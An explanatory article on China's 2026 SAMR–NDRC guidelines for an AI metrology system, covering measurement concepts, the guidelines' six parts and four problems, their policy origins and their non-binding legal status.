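# China's 2026 Guidelines for an AI Metrology System

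## What did China issue, and what is metrology?

The Guidelines for the AI Metrology System and Capacity Building (2026 Edition) (《人工智能计量体系和能力建设指引（2026版）》) are a Chinese government plan for measuring artificial intelligence. Two central bodies issued them in late May 2026: the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which is in charge of measurement, standards and product quality, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the country's economic planning body. The plan aims to make AI performance "measurable, comparable and traceable" (可测量、可比较、可追溯), according to a report by the state news agency Xinhua (Dai 2026, *两部门布局人工智能计量能力建设*). It has six parts and covers the use of AI in 14 fields, including manufacturing, medicine and transport.

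The public learned of the guidelines on 28 May. *两部门发文布局人工智能计量能力建设* (Wang, 2026), a report in the Economic Information Daily based on news from SAMR that day, says only that the two bodies had issued the document "recently" (近日). It doesn't give the date or number of the official notice. *智库论见丨强化人工智能计量能力建设 夯实产业高质量发展基础* (Wei and Zeng, 2026), a commentary in the China Economic Times, dates the joint issue to 28 May, but Wei and Zeng may have used the date of the news, and the notice could be a little older.

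Wei and Zeng sum up the problem behind the document as three questions: which ruler to measure AI with, who should do the measuring, and how. Most discussion of AI testing is about how to measure. Metrologists are particularly concerned with the choice of ruler, which gets less attention.

Metrology News, a trade publication, defines metrology as "the science of measurement". The Chinese word, 计量 (jìliàng), also covers the institutions. Shanghai's market regulator, in *关于促进上海市市场监管系统计量技术机构深化改革和创新发展的指导意见* (2023), describes the city's metrology institutes as a technical force for keeping the nation's units uniform and its measured values accurate and reliable. Chinese has a separate word, 测量 (cèliàng), for the act of measuring. A greengrocer who weighs apples is measuring, while the people who make sure her scale agrees with one in a city two thousand kilometres away are doing metrology. Dai's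 report also uses a much older term, 度量衡, literally "length, volume and weight", for what AI products are supposed to get. Chinese historians use this term for the weights and measures that the first emperor unified in 221 BC.

### From a shop scale to the kilogram

Suppose the greengrocer puts a bag of apples on an electronic scale. The display moves in steps of 5 g and reads 1.000 kg.

A metrologist first defines the quantity that number should represent. The customer is paying for apples, so the quantity of interest is the mass of the apples alone, without the bag or the water on their skins. This is the *measurand*, the exact quantity that a measurement is meant to determine. Defining it matters even for fruit, because a flawless scale still gives the wrong answer if the greengrocer forgets to subtract the bag.

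An inspector from the local market regulator then tests the scale by placing a 1 kg weight on the pan, and the display reads 1.005 kg. Since the display rounds to the nearest 5 g, the inspector adds half-gram weights until it changes to 1.010 kg, which happens after 3.5 g. The display changes at 1.0075 kg, halfway between the two readings, so the scale must have measured the 1 kg weight as 1.004 kg before rounding, which is 4 g too high.

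That comparison is a *calibration*, which establishes an instrument's error by comparing its readings with known values. Calibration does not repair the scale or determine whether it passes. That happens in a separate legal step, verification (检定), in which an inspector compares the error with a permitted limit. The International Organization of Legal Metrology, which drafts model rules for instruments used in trade, allows a scale of this class 5 g of error at this load once it is in use, but only 2.5 g when it is new. The greengrocer's scale therefore passes as a used scale but would have failed as a new one.

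Once the error is known, anyone can correct for it. The scale shows 1.000 kg for the apples and reads 4 g high, so the best estimate of their mass is 996 g. Some doubt remains, mostly because the display rounds, and partly because the inspector could only determine the 4 g to within about half a gram. Metrologists combine independent uncertainties by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. Rounding contributes about 2.9 g and the calibration 0.5 g, so the total is √(2.9² + 0.5²), or about 3 g. The full result is therefore 996 g ± 3 g. The ± 3 g is the *measurement uncertainty*, the stated range within which one can reasonably expect the true value to lie, by convention with about 95% confidence. Unlike the 4 g error, this uncertainty can't be removed by a correction.

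All of this depends on the inspector's weight being a kilogram. A laboratory has checked it against a more accurate weight, which a national institute has checked against an even more accurate one. The national standard of mass is at the top of this chain, and the institute ties it to the international definition of the kilogram. Since 2019, that definition has been based on a fixed value of the Planck constant, a constant of quantum physics.

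| What someone measures or calibrates | What it is compared with | Uncertainty at 1 kg |
|---|---|---|
| The apples | The shop scale, corrected for its error | 3 g |
| The shop scale | The inspector's working weight | 0.5 g |
| The working weight | A provincial laboratory's reference weight | 0.015 g |
| The reference weight | The national standard of mass | 0.0015 g |
| The national standard | The definition of the kilogram | 0.00005 g |

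These figures are illustrative. Those for the working and reference weights are in line with what international rules allow for the usual classes, and a real chain often has one or two more links.

*Traceability* means that an unbroken chain of calibrations, each with a stated uncertainty, links the result "996 g ± 3 g" to an agreed reference. If the provincial laboratory had let the certificate for its reference weight lapse, the greengrocer's display would look the same and her scale might still be accurate, but nobody could quantify how her kilogram relates to anyone else's.

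The uncertainties in the table grow from top to bottom because each comparison inherits the uncertainty above it and adds some of its own. No result can be more certain than the reference behind it. The upper links add almost nothing to the uncertainty of the customer's result, and she would never notice if the national standard's uncertainty were a hundred times larger, at 0.005 g. The national standard has to be so precise because there are many steps below it, and because some users, such as drug makers, need an uncertainty far smaller than 3 g.

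The chain lets people who have never met compare their measurements. If two shops at opposite ends of China get different weights for a bag of apples, they can use the chain to check whether the difference is larger than their uncertainties allow. This is the aim behind the guidelines' three-word slogan, which fits the example fairly well. A thing is measurable once someone has defined the measurand, and two results are comparable once they share a reference.

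The slogan's third word, 追溯 (zhuīsù), fits less neatly. The technical Chinese term for metrological traceability is 溯源 (sùyuán), "tracing to the source", which Wei and Zeng use when they write about building a traceability system for AI. 追溯 is a broader everyday word that Chinese writers also use for following food back through a supply chain, and the same commentary uses it for tracing responsibility (责任追溯) when something goes wrong. A good log of who ran which test on which version of a model would make a result traceable in the everyday sense, but it would not connect the result to an agreed reference, as metrological traceability requires. The difference matters because everyday traceability is much easier to achieve.

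### Measurement standards, written standards, testing and certification

English uses the word "standard" for two quite different things, and much of the confusion in foreign reports on the guidelines starts there.

The weights in the example are measurement standards, in Chinese 计量标准 (jìliàng biāozhǔn). A measurement standard is an object, a device or, in the AI case, possibly a dataset, whose value is known well enough that people can check other things against it. The highest standards in the country are called 计量基准 (jìliàng jīzhǔn). Institutes build standards, store them carefully and compare them with one another. In its paper, the Shanghai regulator set a goal for the city's institutes to establish 计量基准 and 计量标准 of an internationally advanced level by 2025. It also asked them to develop reference materials, which are substances with certified properties.

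A written standard, 标准 (biāozhǔn), is a text that a committee drafts and an authority publishes. A manufacturer can comply with it or fail to, whereas one can only compare something with a kilogram weight. A recent written standard is GB/Z 177-2026, a series for grading the intelligence of AI-enabled consumer devices. SAMR and two ministries published it on 8 May 2026, three weeks before news of the guidelines, according to SESEC (2026), the office of the Seconded European Standardisation Expert in China.

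A document that deals only with measurement can still be a written standard. In November 2026, SAMR approved a guidance document on performance indicators and test methods for AI computing clusters, according to Yicai's *《智能计算集群效能指标与测试方法》指导性技术文件发布* (2026). The document came from a national standardisation working group, and it explains how to test a cluster but does not supply anything of known value to test against.

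Metrologists add to the confusion by writing their own kind of document, the metrological technical specification (计量技术规范, jìliàng jìshù guīfàn). A call for provincial projects from Fujian's market regulator (2026) lists the categories: regulations for verifying instruments, specifications for calibrating them, and a remaining group of methods and rules, which already includes technical requirements for standard reference data and methods for the traceability of algorithms. Most specifications cover more everyday subjects. One of 65 that SAMR issued around the start of September 2026 is for calibrating the devices that shops and food factories use to detect stale cooking oil, according to CCTV News's *市场监管总局发布65项国家计量技术规范* (2026). In the greengrocer's shop, the specification is the procedure that the inspector follows, and the weight is the measurement standard.

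Testing and certification are later steps. A laboratory tests a new model of scale by loading it to its limit, heating it and shaking it to find out how it behaves. A certification body reviews the results and attests that the model meets a written standard. China requires certification for a range of goods before they go on sale, and SESEC reports that the certification authority tightened the rules for power banks and lithium batteries on 31 May 2026. Chinese officials separate these activities on paper. An explanatory note on a local Shenzhen standard, *《企业应用质量基础设施效能评价规范》解读*, lists four elements of "quality infrastructure": metrology, standards, inspection and testing (检验检测), and certification and accreditation (认证认可). Accreditation is a judgement on whether a laboratory or certifier is competent to do its work.

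The four depend on one another. A certificate is only as reliable as the tests behind it, and the tests are only as reliable as the instruments. A laboratory can follow a written test method exactly and still report a wrong number because its instruments have drifted and nobody has calibrated them. Two laboratories could therefore follow the same rulebook for AI tests and still get results they can't compare. Metrology is supposed to prevent this.

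According to Dai's Chinese report, the guidelines promote the establishment of 计量标准 for AI that is reliable, safe and trustworthy. The Chinese term refers to measurement references, but its natural English translation, "AI metrology standards", will almost certainly make an English reader think of a set of rules. A few lines later, the report says China will develop 计量标准装置, "measurement standard devices", with its own intellectual property, which can only mean equipment. Xinhua's *Chinese authorities unveil roadmap for AI metrology capacity building* (2026) also uses "standards" for documents, translating 计量技术规范 (metrological technical specifications) as "metrological technical standards". In *China standardizes AI testing to push industry from scale to quality*, a report for the regulatory news service MLex, Li (2026) wrote that China "is establishing national standards for measuring artificial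 intelligence performance". Much of what SAMR and NDRC are planning is a stock of reference datasets, devices and calibration methods, but these English phrases, though each is defensible, would together lead a reader to expect a rulebook with pass marks.

Translation is only partly to blame for the blurring of metrology and standards. *给人工智能装上“仪表盘”* (2026), a commentary in the state-run Economic Daily, welcomes a shift from "making wheels" to "setting standards" (定标准), and in the same sentence names metrology and standards as two separate things. The idea itself is also hard to grasp, however it is worded. A measurement standard (计量标准) for mass is easy to picture, but one for checking whether an AI system is "trustworthy" (可信) is much harder to picture, even for a Chinese reader who knows exactly what the term means.

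China's plan for written AI standards is a separate document, the 2024 guide to standardisation in the AI industry, which NDRC issued together with other bodies. It covers how to research, draft, apply and internationalise written standards, and has been translated by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. In English reports, China's "AI standards" may refer to the products of that plan, the measurement standards of the 2026 guidelines, or both. The quickest way to tell is to check whether 计量 comes before 标准 in the original.

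### SAMR, NDRC and the National Institute of Metrology

SAMR is a ministry-level body with an unusually wide remit that covers all four elements of quality infrastructure, which are handled by different departments. The Metrology Department drew up the national work priorities for 2026, a list of 53 tasks, according to SESEC's *SAMR Sets 53 Metrology Work Priorities in 2026*. Sun Wei, deputy head of the department for standards innovation, presented the work on written standards for AI applications at a press conference on 24 November 2026, as the Economic Daily's *市场监管总局：大力推进“人工智能+”行业应用标准国际化布局* (2026) reported. A third department handles the licensing of testing laboratories, on which SAMR (2026) issued new rules in April. The national administrations for standardisation and for certification also sit within SAMR.

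SAMR routinely issues technical specifications for metrology. It issued 101 in the first half of 2026, 23% more than a year earlier, and has so far approved 72 national committees of metrology specialists, according to China Market Regulation News's *市场监管总局上半年发布101项国家计量技术规范* (2026). Local market regulators carry out the supervision. The Legal Daily's *市场监管总局发布一批诚信计量典型案例* (2026) describes several schemes that SAMR presented as models in the autumn, including one in Shaoxing for price-computing scales in produce markets and another in Rizhao for fuel pumps.

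NDRC drafts the five-year plans, reviews large investment projects and coordinates industrial policy across ministries, but does no calibration. It links the guidelines to the wider economic programme, in particular the "AI Plus" initiative for spreading AI through the economy. The five-year plan for 2026–2030 commits the government to that initiative.

The National Institute of Metrology (中国计量科学研究院) in Beijing, part of SAMR, is the scientific institution at the top of the calibration chain. It keeps most of the national measurement standards, including the one for mass, and compares them with those of other countries so that a Chinese kilogram and a French one agree. Provincial institutes send it their best references for calibration. Its scientists also help write specifications. The national drafting plan for 2025, *2025年国家计量技术规范制定、修订计划*, lists the institute among the drafters of additional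 test requirements for water meters.

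## What do the guidelines ask for?

The guidelines mostly ask for things that do not exist yet: reference datasets, calibration devices, agreed methods, and centres to develop them. A limited search for the exact Chinese title did not find the full text. The best substitute is SAMR's own summary, which Dai reported for Xinhua and Wang reported more briefly for the Economic Information Daily.

SAMR organized its summary around four problems and their remedies. It also listed the titles of the document's six parts, but didn't say which remedies belong to which part. Wei and Zeng give the most detailed account in their part-by-part commentary, though they rarely quote the document and don't always separate its provisions from what they hope it will achieve.

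### The six parts

The first part, foundational support (基础支撑), is closest to the weights in the greengrocer's example. According to Wei and Zeng, it covers top-level national standards (计量基准), reference materials, reference datasets, test datasets, and a system for passing values down from one level to the next. They say that computing performance, data quality, model ability and system reliability lack a common basis for measurement. One product of this part might be a few thousand chest scans with diagnoses that a panel of specialists has confirmed. A provincial laboratory could use them to check the test data of a company that sells diagnostic software, much as it uses its reference weight to check the inspector's. Reference materials are physical substances, which would make sense for an AI system that analyses blood samples, for example.

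General technologies (通用技术), the second part, are what nearly every AI system needs: computing power, data, algorithms, and ways to train a model and put it into service. Wei and Zeng complain that suppliers define computing efficiency, training cost and energy use differently, which makes their figures hard to check or compare. Suppose two data centres each report using 1 kWh of electricity to generate a million words, but the first meters only its chips while the second meters the whole building, including the cooling. If cooling and other overheads add 30% to the first centre's figure, it uses 1.3 kWh by the second's definition and is the less efficient of the two. A common method would prevent this mismatch. SAMR's November guidance on computing clusters, which Yicai reported, partly provides one for training and running large models.

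The third part is titled "core technologies" (核心技术), and commentators read it in two ways. Wei and Zeng take this to mean the core technologies of AI, such as image recognition, language processing, reasoning and decision-making. They expect this part to produce measures of how well a model understands and reasons, how good its output is and how reliably it makes decisions. They regard leaderboard positions, parameter counts and demonstrations as poor evidence of how a system performs in real use, and they want evaluation to move from static tests to "dynamic verification" (动态验证). On this reading, the result might be a test rig that runs a delivery robot on the same street in sun, rain and fog and reports its error rate in each condition, with the uncertainty.

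An unnamed scholar in the China Business Times's *计量让人工智能更精细* (2026) instead says this part includes research on monitoring the internal states of AI systems to make algorithms transparent. That sounds more like a core technology of measurement than of AI. The part's title allows both readings, and the part may well contain both kinds of work, but Wei and Zeng's reading is probably more reliable. The article also quotes a professor on combining AI with econometrics (计量经济学), the statistical study of economies, which has little to do with metrology although the Chinese terms share the characters 计量.

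Part four concerns metrological technical specifications (计量技术规范). In Wei and Zeng's account, these should cover the method, the equipment, the test environment, the way to express a result and the way to work out its uncertainty. They name five gaps:

- evaluating large models
- calibrating smart sensors
- verifying the reliability of algorithms
- testing the security of systems
- assessing the quality of data

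A specification for large models might set which version and settings a laboratory tests, how many times it repeats each question, and how it calculates an uncertainty from the variation in the answers. Reporting an uncertainty would be a change, because developers often publish benchmark scores without one. Provinces could act before the central government does. The call for projects from Fujian's market regulator, which mentions methods for the traceability of algorithms, is open to topics that no national specification covers yet.

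The fifth part covers the metrology service industry (计量服务产业), the organisations that would do this work for customers. *Advancing AI Metrology Capabilities* (Tang, 2026) translates the term as "industrial metrology industry", which suggests measurement in factories. "Metrology service industry", used by the state broadcaster CGTN (2026), is closer to the Chinese. Wei and Zeng expect metrology institutes, universities, leading companies and independent laboratories to offer testing, calibration, evaluation and certification, with public bodies providing a basic service that small firms can afford.

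GRG Metrology (广电计量), a publicly traded, state-controlled testing company, already sells some of this. It told investors on 27 October that it tests datasets, algorithms, large models, computing power and robots, and helps clients register large models with the authorities, according to the National Business Daily's *广电计量* (2026). The company described the business as small and still developing. The business also depends on the first part of the guidelines, because without agreed references a laboratory can score a client's dataset but has little to calibrate its own scoring against.

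The sixth part (智能赋能计量) is about using AI to improve metrology, rather than measuring AI. Wei and Zeng mention machine learning and computer vision for collecting readings, spotting anomalies, calibrating equipment and searching through specifications. The Beijing News's *在合肥，看见中国计量的最小刻度* (2026) describes an example, a humanoid robot that the Jiangsu provincial metrology institute showed at an exhibition in Hefei in November. The robot picks up a pressure gauge, mounts it, reads it, determines whether it passes and issues the certificate. Chinese law requires these gauges to be verified, and oil, chemical and power plants have a great many of them. Zheng Shengqing, who heads the institute's thermal laboratory, said the robot works three to five times as fast as a person and records every step, which makes the work "traceable" (可追溯) in the everyday sense.

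In a more clerical example, Nanjing's metrology institute has launched a software agent that moves data between a company's instrument records and the city's metrology platform, according to the China Business Times. The company can use it to submit an instrument for testing, follow progress and download the certificate. The sixth part should be the easiest to carry out, because a quantity like pressure already has a definition, a unit and a chain of standards, and AI only has to do some of the work.

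### The four problems

SAMR gave each of its four problems a catchword. The table follows Dai's report, which has the fullest version of the summary.

| Catchword | Problem | Remedy in the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| "Inaccurate measurement" (测不准) | Algorithms are opaque "black boxes", and their decisions are hard to explain | Research on monitoring and characterising the internal states of AI systems; measurement standards for reliable, safe and trustworthy AI |
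| "Weights and measures" (度量衡) | AI products lack common reference values | National centres for developing and applying measurement technology; measurement standard devices with Chinese intellectual property; the ability to measure models, computing efficiency and data quality |
| "All industries" (全产业) | Industries find it hard to assess quality as they go digital | Metrology in 14 fields; research on key parameters such as the reliability of diagnostic algorithms |
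| "Data famine" (数据荒) | Data for training and evaluating algorithms is scarce | Datasets "with the highest metrological characteristics", standard reference datasets and test datasets; a mechanism for sharing them securely |

The first remedy doesn't quite fit its catchword. An inspector can measure the error of a shop scale without opening the case, and a laboratory can measure how often a black-box program gets a diagnosis wrong without looking inside it. Looking inside may help to explain the mistakes or predict new ones, but it isn't needed to count them. SAMR doesn't say which internal states it has in mind or what unit they would be measured in. The Economic Daily sorts the difficulties differently, into measuring inaccurately, being unable to compare and having trouble tracing (测不准、比不了、难追溯). That list mirrors the guidelines' slogan and separates the accuracy of a measurement from the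 transparency of the thing measured better than SAMR's does.

The main remedy for the second problem is equipment. *两部门推动人工智能计量体系和能力建设* (Su, 2026) connects this remedy with a line in the 2026–2030 five-year plan that calls for new calibration instruments, including ones for quantum metrology and in-situ metrology. Quantum metrology uses the sensitivity of quantum systems to measure things like magnetic fields and time. In-situ metrology means calibrating something where it is used instead of taking it to a laboratory.

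A drone from the National Institute of Metrology, also on show in Hefei, illustrates the second kind. Laboratories used to bring drones to a fixed site to calibrate how precisely they control their paths. The institute's drone flies alongside another drone and calibrates it on that drone's own route. Huang Yao, who heads the laboratory responsible, told the Beijing News that the method improves absolute positioning accuracy from metres to centimetres.

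A "measurement standard device" is easier to imagine for position, which is a physical quantity, than for an algorithm. For an algorithm, it would probably be a computer that holds reference data and runs a fixed test under controlled conditions, but SAMR gives no example. The summary groups models, computing efficiency and data quality as one "full chain" (全链条). Electricity meters and processor clocks already provide much of what is needed to measure computing efficiency, but nothing comparable exists for models.

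The third problem, according to Wei and Zeng, is that customers don't dare to use AI products and don't know how to choose between them, because they have no professional means of judging whether a model will be stable, suit their data or repay its cost. The remedy is to work out which parameters matter in each field.

A separate policy addresses the fourth problem, scarce data. A draft plan for industry datasets treated data as a growing bottleneck, especially for robots and other systems that act in the physical world, according to CSET's translation, *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026). The government released the final version on 8 June, less than two weeks after news of the guidelines.

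SAMR expects its own datasets to provide "grain" (粮草) for both training and evaluation, but these uses have different requirements. Developers want as much training data as they can get. A reference dataset for evaluation can be fairly small, but someone has to verify every label, and developers should not train on it, because a model trained on the answers will score well without being any better. The sharing mechanism in the guidelines is supposed to break down barriers between industries, but the summary doesn't make clear whether it would reserve some datasets for testing. The Economic Daily predicts that the datasets will greatly reduce the cost of trial and error, but it gives no estimate.

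### The 14 fields and the case of diagnosis

SAMR names only three of the 14 fields: smart manufacturing, smart healthcare and smart transport. Dai, Wang, Su and Tang list the same three and no others. A fourth may be smart supervision (智慧监管), meaning regulators' use of digital tools, which SAMR calls a "key field" in describing its next steps. SAMR says it wants to help industry assess quality and give the public a greater sense of security and benefit from AI. Li describes the aim more narrowly, writing that the framework targets sectors "where unreliable AI could cause real harm", which is a sensible reading of healthcare and transport.

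SAMR mentions only one parameter, the reliability of AI diagnostic algorithms, and doesn't define it. Chinese ethical guidance on AI medical imaging research suggests what a definition could include. A subcommittee of the national science ethics committee drew up the guidance, and the Ministry of Science and Technology published it in August. Liu (2026) reports in *从原则倡导到精细指导，AI医学影像伦理治理迈出关键一步* that it calls for suitable levels of sensitivity and specificity, repeated tests, and checks that the results hold on other devices, in other hospitals and with other groups of patients.

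Sensitivity is the share of sick patients whom the program identifies, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it clears. Suppose a program looks for lung tumours in scans from 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have one. If it finds 90 of the 100, its sensitivity is 90%. If it clears 855 of the other 900, its specificity is 95%. A developer can raise either figure while lowering the other by changing how readily the program flags a scan, so a hospital needs both.

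Suppose the same program finds only 84 out of 100 tumours at a second hospital. With so few cases, chance gives the first result an uncertainty of about 6 percentage points and the second about 7. The difference between the hospitals is 6 points, with an uncertainty of √(6² + 7²), or about 9. The program may be worse at the second hospital, perhaps because of a different scanner, or the tumours in that sample may happen to be slightly harder to find. If each hospital had 1,000 tumour cases and the percentages stayed the same, the uncertainty of the difference would fall to about 3 points, and chance would no longer be a good explanation.

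The calculation assumes that we know which patients have tumours. If the radiologists who labelled the scans missed some, both hospitals' figures are wrong, and testing more cases won't show by how much. A metrology institute could certify the labels and state how uncertain they are. It could also define the measurand, the exact quantity to be measured, since a program may be reliable at finding large tumours but poor at finding small ones, and "reliability" alone doesn't specify which is meant. At least in Liu's account, the ethical guidance doesn't specify the required levels beyond a "suitable standard" (适宜标准).

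The coverage of the guidelines includes no comparable example for manufacturing or transport. The scholar in the China Business Times says only that the system could help optimise parameters in smart manufacturing. The scholar also places the 14 fields under the fifth part, the metrology service industry, which would mean that laboratories are supposed to develop these measurements largely as services for each sector.

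### Targets, duties and next steps

SAMR's summary contains no numerical target, deadline or budget, and assigns no tasks to named institutes, ministries or companies. The guidelines call for "a batch" (一批) of measurement standard devices but don't specify how many or for which properties. Chinese planners are often more specific. For example, they aimed for more than 50 new written national and industry standards for AI by 2026.

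The full document could contain details that SAMR left out, but Wei and Zeng's advice makes this less likely. They write that success depends on turning "directional requirements" (方向性要求) into lists of tasks and projects, each with a lead body, supporting bodies and a completion date. They would have little reason to ask for these if the guidelines already had them. They also suggest that regions with a strong AI industry go first.

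The English coverage can make the demands sound firmer than they do in Chinese. Tang writes that the guideline "mandates" the development of datasets, while Dai writes in Chinese that it "explicitly proposes" (明确提出) developing them.

SAMR has announced that it will build a number of centres for developing and applying AI measurement technology, and that it will start with pilots in priority fields such as smart supervision and smart healthcare. The pilots should produce examples of "AI + metrology" that other places can copy. Dai names SAMR as the body that will build the centres, while Wang attributes the work to "relevant departments" (相关部门). Wang's phrase may be a looser wording of the same announcement, or it may mean that others will share the job. Neither Dai nor Wang gives a start date.

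The two pilot fields would probably involve different work. In healthcare, the obvious task is to measure AI, as in the tumour example. In supervision, regulators are more likely to use AI to monitor ordinary instruments. The Beijing News reports that pilots in "smart metrology supervision" began in October and deal with hidden software that makes electricity meters, water meters and car chargers give false readings. An inspector who visits in person can easily miss this software. The newspaper doesn't link these pilots to the guidelines, but they closely match the sixth part, and they could succeed even if nobody has worked out how to measure an AI model.

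## Why did China issue the guidelines, and how binding are they?

The guidelines grew out of a fifteen-year plan to modernise measurement and a more recent drive to spread AI through the economy. They assign work to officials, but companies cannot be penalised just for ignoring them. Regulators could change that by including the new measurements in rules that bind companies.

### The policies that led to the guidelines

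The older line of policy starts with the Metrology Development Plan (2021–2035), which the State Council, China's cabinet, released in January 2022. China Daily's *China issues plan to develop metrology* (2022) reported that the State Council wanted a modern measurement system by 2025 and one with quantum metrology at its core by 2035. AI was only one of many fields that metrologists were supposed to support. The official English summary, gov.cn's *China to further develop metrology* (2022), lists it as "artificial and intelligent manufacturing", presumably a slip for AI and smart manufacturing.

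Provinces then wrote their own plans. In *内蒙古自治区贯彻落实《计量发展规划（2021—2035年）》实施方案* (2022), Inner Mongolia's government hoped to lead the country in measuring carbon and dairy products, and wanted supervisors to shift their attention from instruments to data (从管器具向管数据). "Data" here most likely means instrument readings, but the shift made it easier to imagine applying metrology to things other than devices.

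By 2025 AI had become a higher priority. In its opinions on manufacturing metrology, which the German research institute MERICS summarised, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) listed AI among the fields with measurement problems to solve. MIIT wanted breakthroughs in 100 measurement and calibration technologies by 2027, though not all of them for AI.

On 9 July 2025 SAMR and MIIT issued an action plan for 2025–2030 on metrology in ten industries, including AI. Economic Information Daily's *Laying the Foundation for New Quality Productive Forces* (2025) gives SAMR's reasons. Many companies couldn't afford to build measuring capacity, while metrology institutes had some capacity but often didn't understand what industry needed. As a result, industry could not measure some things at all and measured others incompletely or too inaccurately. The complaint about accuracy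 reappears in the 2026 guidelines as the catchword "inaccurate measurement" (测不准). SAMR was also worried about China's dependence on imported chips and instruments, which helps explain why the guidelines call for measurement devices with Chinese intellectual property.

Under the action plan, SAMR and MIIT collect project proposals and assign the most important ones to leading institutions. Zhitong Finance's *The two departments jointly launched a call for 2026 measurement projects* (2026) reports that they opened a new round in August 2026. BMTA's *China's 2030 metrology action plan* (2025) describes what seems to be the same plan and gives targets of more than 50 core technologies and 100 new devices by 2030. SAMR and MIIT also intended to include key projects in the next five-year plan and NDRC's major programmes. That may be why NDRC co-signed the guidelines ten months later, although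 neither body has explained the arrangement.

The AI line of policy is more recent. In August 2025 the State Council published its opinions on the "AI Plus" initiative, setting targets of more than 70% adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It also called for a system for assessing what models can do (模型能力评估体系). Ordinary benchmarks could serve that purpose without metrology, but with such high adoption targets, many buyers would soon have to tell good AI from bad, and SAMR could offer to help. SAMR was already part of the initiative. In January 2026 it joined NDRC and six other bodies in publishing opinions on AI in manufacturing, which CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) translates.

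AI was still a small item in SAMR's metrology priorities for 2026, published on 28 February. SESEC's summary lists it alongside biology as a subject for "forward-looking initiatives", while SAMR's plans for retail scales, fuel pumps and car chargers were more concrete. The five-year plan for 2026–2030 then committed to AI Plus and called for new calibration instruments. Its examples were quantum and in-situ metrology, but the guidelines extended the idea to AI models and datasets.

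### Has China turned from scale to quality?

SAMR says the guidelines mark a "critical shift", in Xinhua's translation, from simply expanding computing power and scale to improving quality and strengthening foundations.

Two weeks later the Economic Daily repeated this almost word for word, but made the slightly more modest claim that the guidelines were a "key step" (关键一步) in that direction. The China Business Times went further, predicting that the AI industry would stop piling up computing power and chasing quantity with little regard for practical results or a sustainable business model. Neither newspaper gives figures for computing power or quality, before or after. The articles show the official line in June, but they are not independent evidence that anyone had changed course.

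Some evidence supports SAMR's explanation. Within about seven months, SAMR approved grades for AI devices, issued the guidelines and approved a test method for computing clusters. All three concern how well AI works rather than how much of it there is. *划定人工智能终端“聪明标尺”* (Zhang and Gong, 2026), written by researchers at an NDRC institute, says companies had been stretching and abusing the idea of a smart device, so officials had a real problem to address.

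But China has kept building computing power. The AI Plus opinions themselves called for progress on very large computing clusters. In February 2025 Alibaba announced that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, a period that extends well past the guidelines' release. In 2026 NDRC and three other bodies issued a plan for AI and energy to support each other, translated in Sinocism's *Action Plan for Promoting Two-Way Empowerment Between Artificial Intelligence and Energy* (2026). Supplying data centres with electricity is one of the plan's two aims.

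Local plans look much the same. Chongqing's planning commission put the supply of computing power ahead of data and models in the foundations chapter of its draft AI plan for 2026–2030 (*重庆市“十五五”“人工智能+”发展规划（2026-2030年）（征求意见稿）*). The city's final plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), is dated 31 July, two months after the guidelines. By 2030 the city wants strong support from computing power, algorithms and data, a core AI industry worth more than 250 billion yuan, and adoption above 90%. It also wants a basically complete system of safety governance, but the numerical targets are for industry size and adoption.

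The industry's forecasters didn't expect a change of direction either. *人工智能将迎来进一步升级跃迁* (2026), a January outlook from the research institute CCID, put China's core AI industry at more than 900 billion yuan as of September 2025. Its first prediction for 2026 was further growth in scale.

On this evidence, the guidelines add quality as a goal while keeping scale. SAMR does not decide how many data centres China builds, so it could not have announced an end to the policy of building at scale. The two goals are also compatible. According to Yicai, CCTV News described the November test method for computing clusters as support for planning and building computing infrastructure as well as running it efficiently. Planners who can compare clusters properly may build better ones, and may well build more of them. A real shift away from scale would show up in investment decisions, for instance if NDRC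 refused to back a data centre because its measured efficiency was poor.

### What legal force do the guidelines have?

The Chinese title uses the word 指引 (zhǐyǐn), roughly "guidance", which is not a separate legal category in Chinese law. Ministries use it for documents that give general direction, and it sounds softer than 规定 (provisions) or 办法 (measures), the usual titles for binding rules.

| Type of document | Who issues it | Penalty for a company that ignores it | Example |
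|---|---|---|---|
| Law (法律) | The national legislature | Yes, of any kind | Metrology Law |
| Departmental rule (部门规章) | One or more ministries, by formal order | Yes, but only warnings, public criticism and limited fines, unless a higher law allows more | Interim measures on human-like AI services |
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | The State Council or a body it authorises, usually SAMR | Yes, under the Standardisation Law and other laws | GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI-generated content |
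| Guiding technical document (GB/Z) | SAMR | No | GB/Z 177-2026, on grading AI devices |
| Guidelines (指引) | Any ministry | No | The AI metrology guidelines |

The last row follows from the Administrative Penalty Law, which lets only laws, regulations and formal rules create penalties and expressly bars all other official documents from doing so. The document is very unlikely to be a binding rule that happens to be titled "guidelines", because according to Wang's report, SAMR and NDRC 印发 (printed and circulated) it, as ministries do with plans and notices. A departmental rule needs an order signed by the minister, or by both ministers for a joint rule.

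Nothing in SAMR's summary places a duty on companies. The China Business Times calls the AI metrology system "a standard framework set by the state" (国家制定的标准框架), which could easily suggest that companies have to comply.

Within the government, lower-level offices are expected to act on documents like these guidelines, and superiors often say so. Chongqing's government, for example, told its districts and departments to implement the city's AI plan conscientiously (请认真贯彻执行). A provincial metrology institute that did nothing about AI would have to explain why and might lose project money, while a software company that did nothing would at most miss an opportunity.

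Chinese regulators do punish companies over AI, but on other grounds. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a digest by the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that the Cyberspace Administration, which supervises online content, dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products in the first phase of a 2026 campaign. It also reports that the measures on human-like AI services listed in the table took effect in July.

### The 2024 guide and the device grades

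Two other documents are easy to confuse with the guidelines. Neither binds companies.

The 2024 guide to standardisation in the AI industry governs which written standards China drafts for AI and its applications, and how it drafts them. CSET's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* shows that the guide divides the industry into four layers: a base of computing power, algorithms and data; development frameworks; models; and applications. The metrology guidelines cover many of the same areas, but they steer the building of measuring capacity. A committee working under the 2024 guide might write a standard requiring a diagnostic program to find 90% of tumours, while an institute working under the metrology guidelines would provide the certified scans for checking whether it does.

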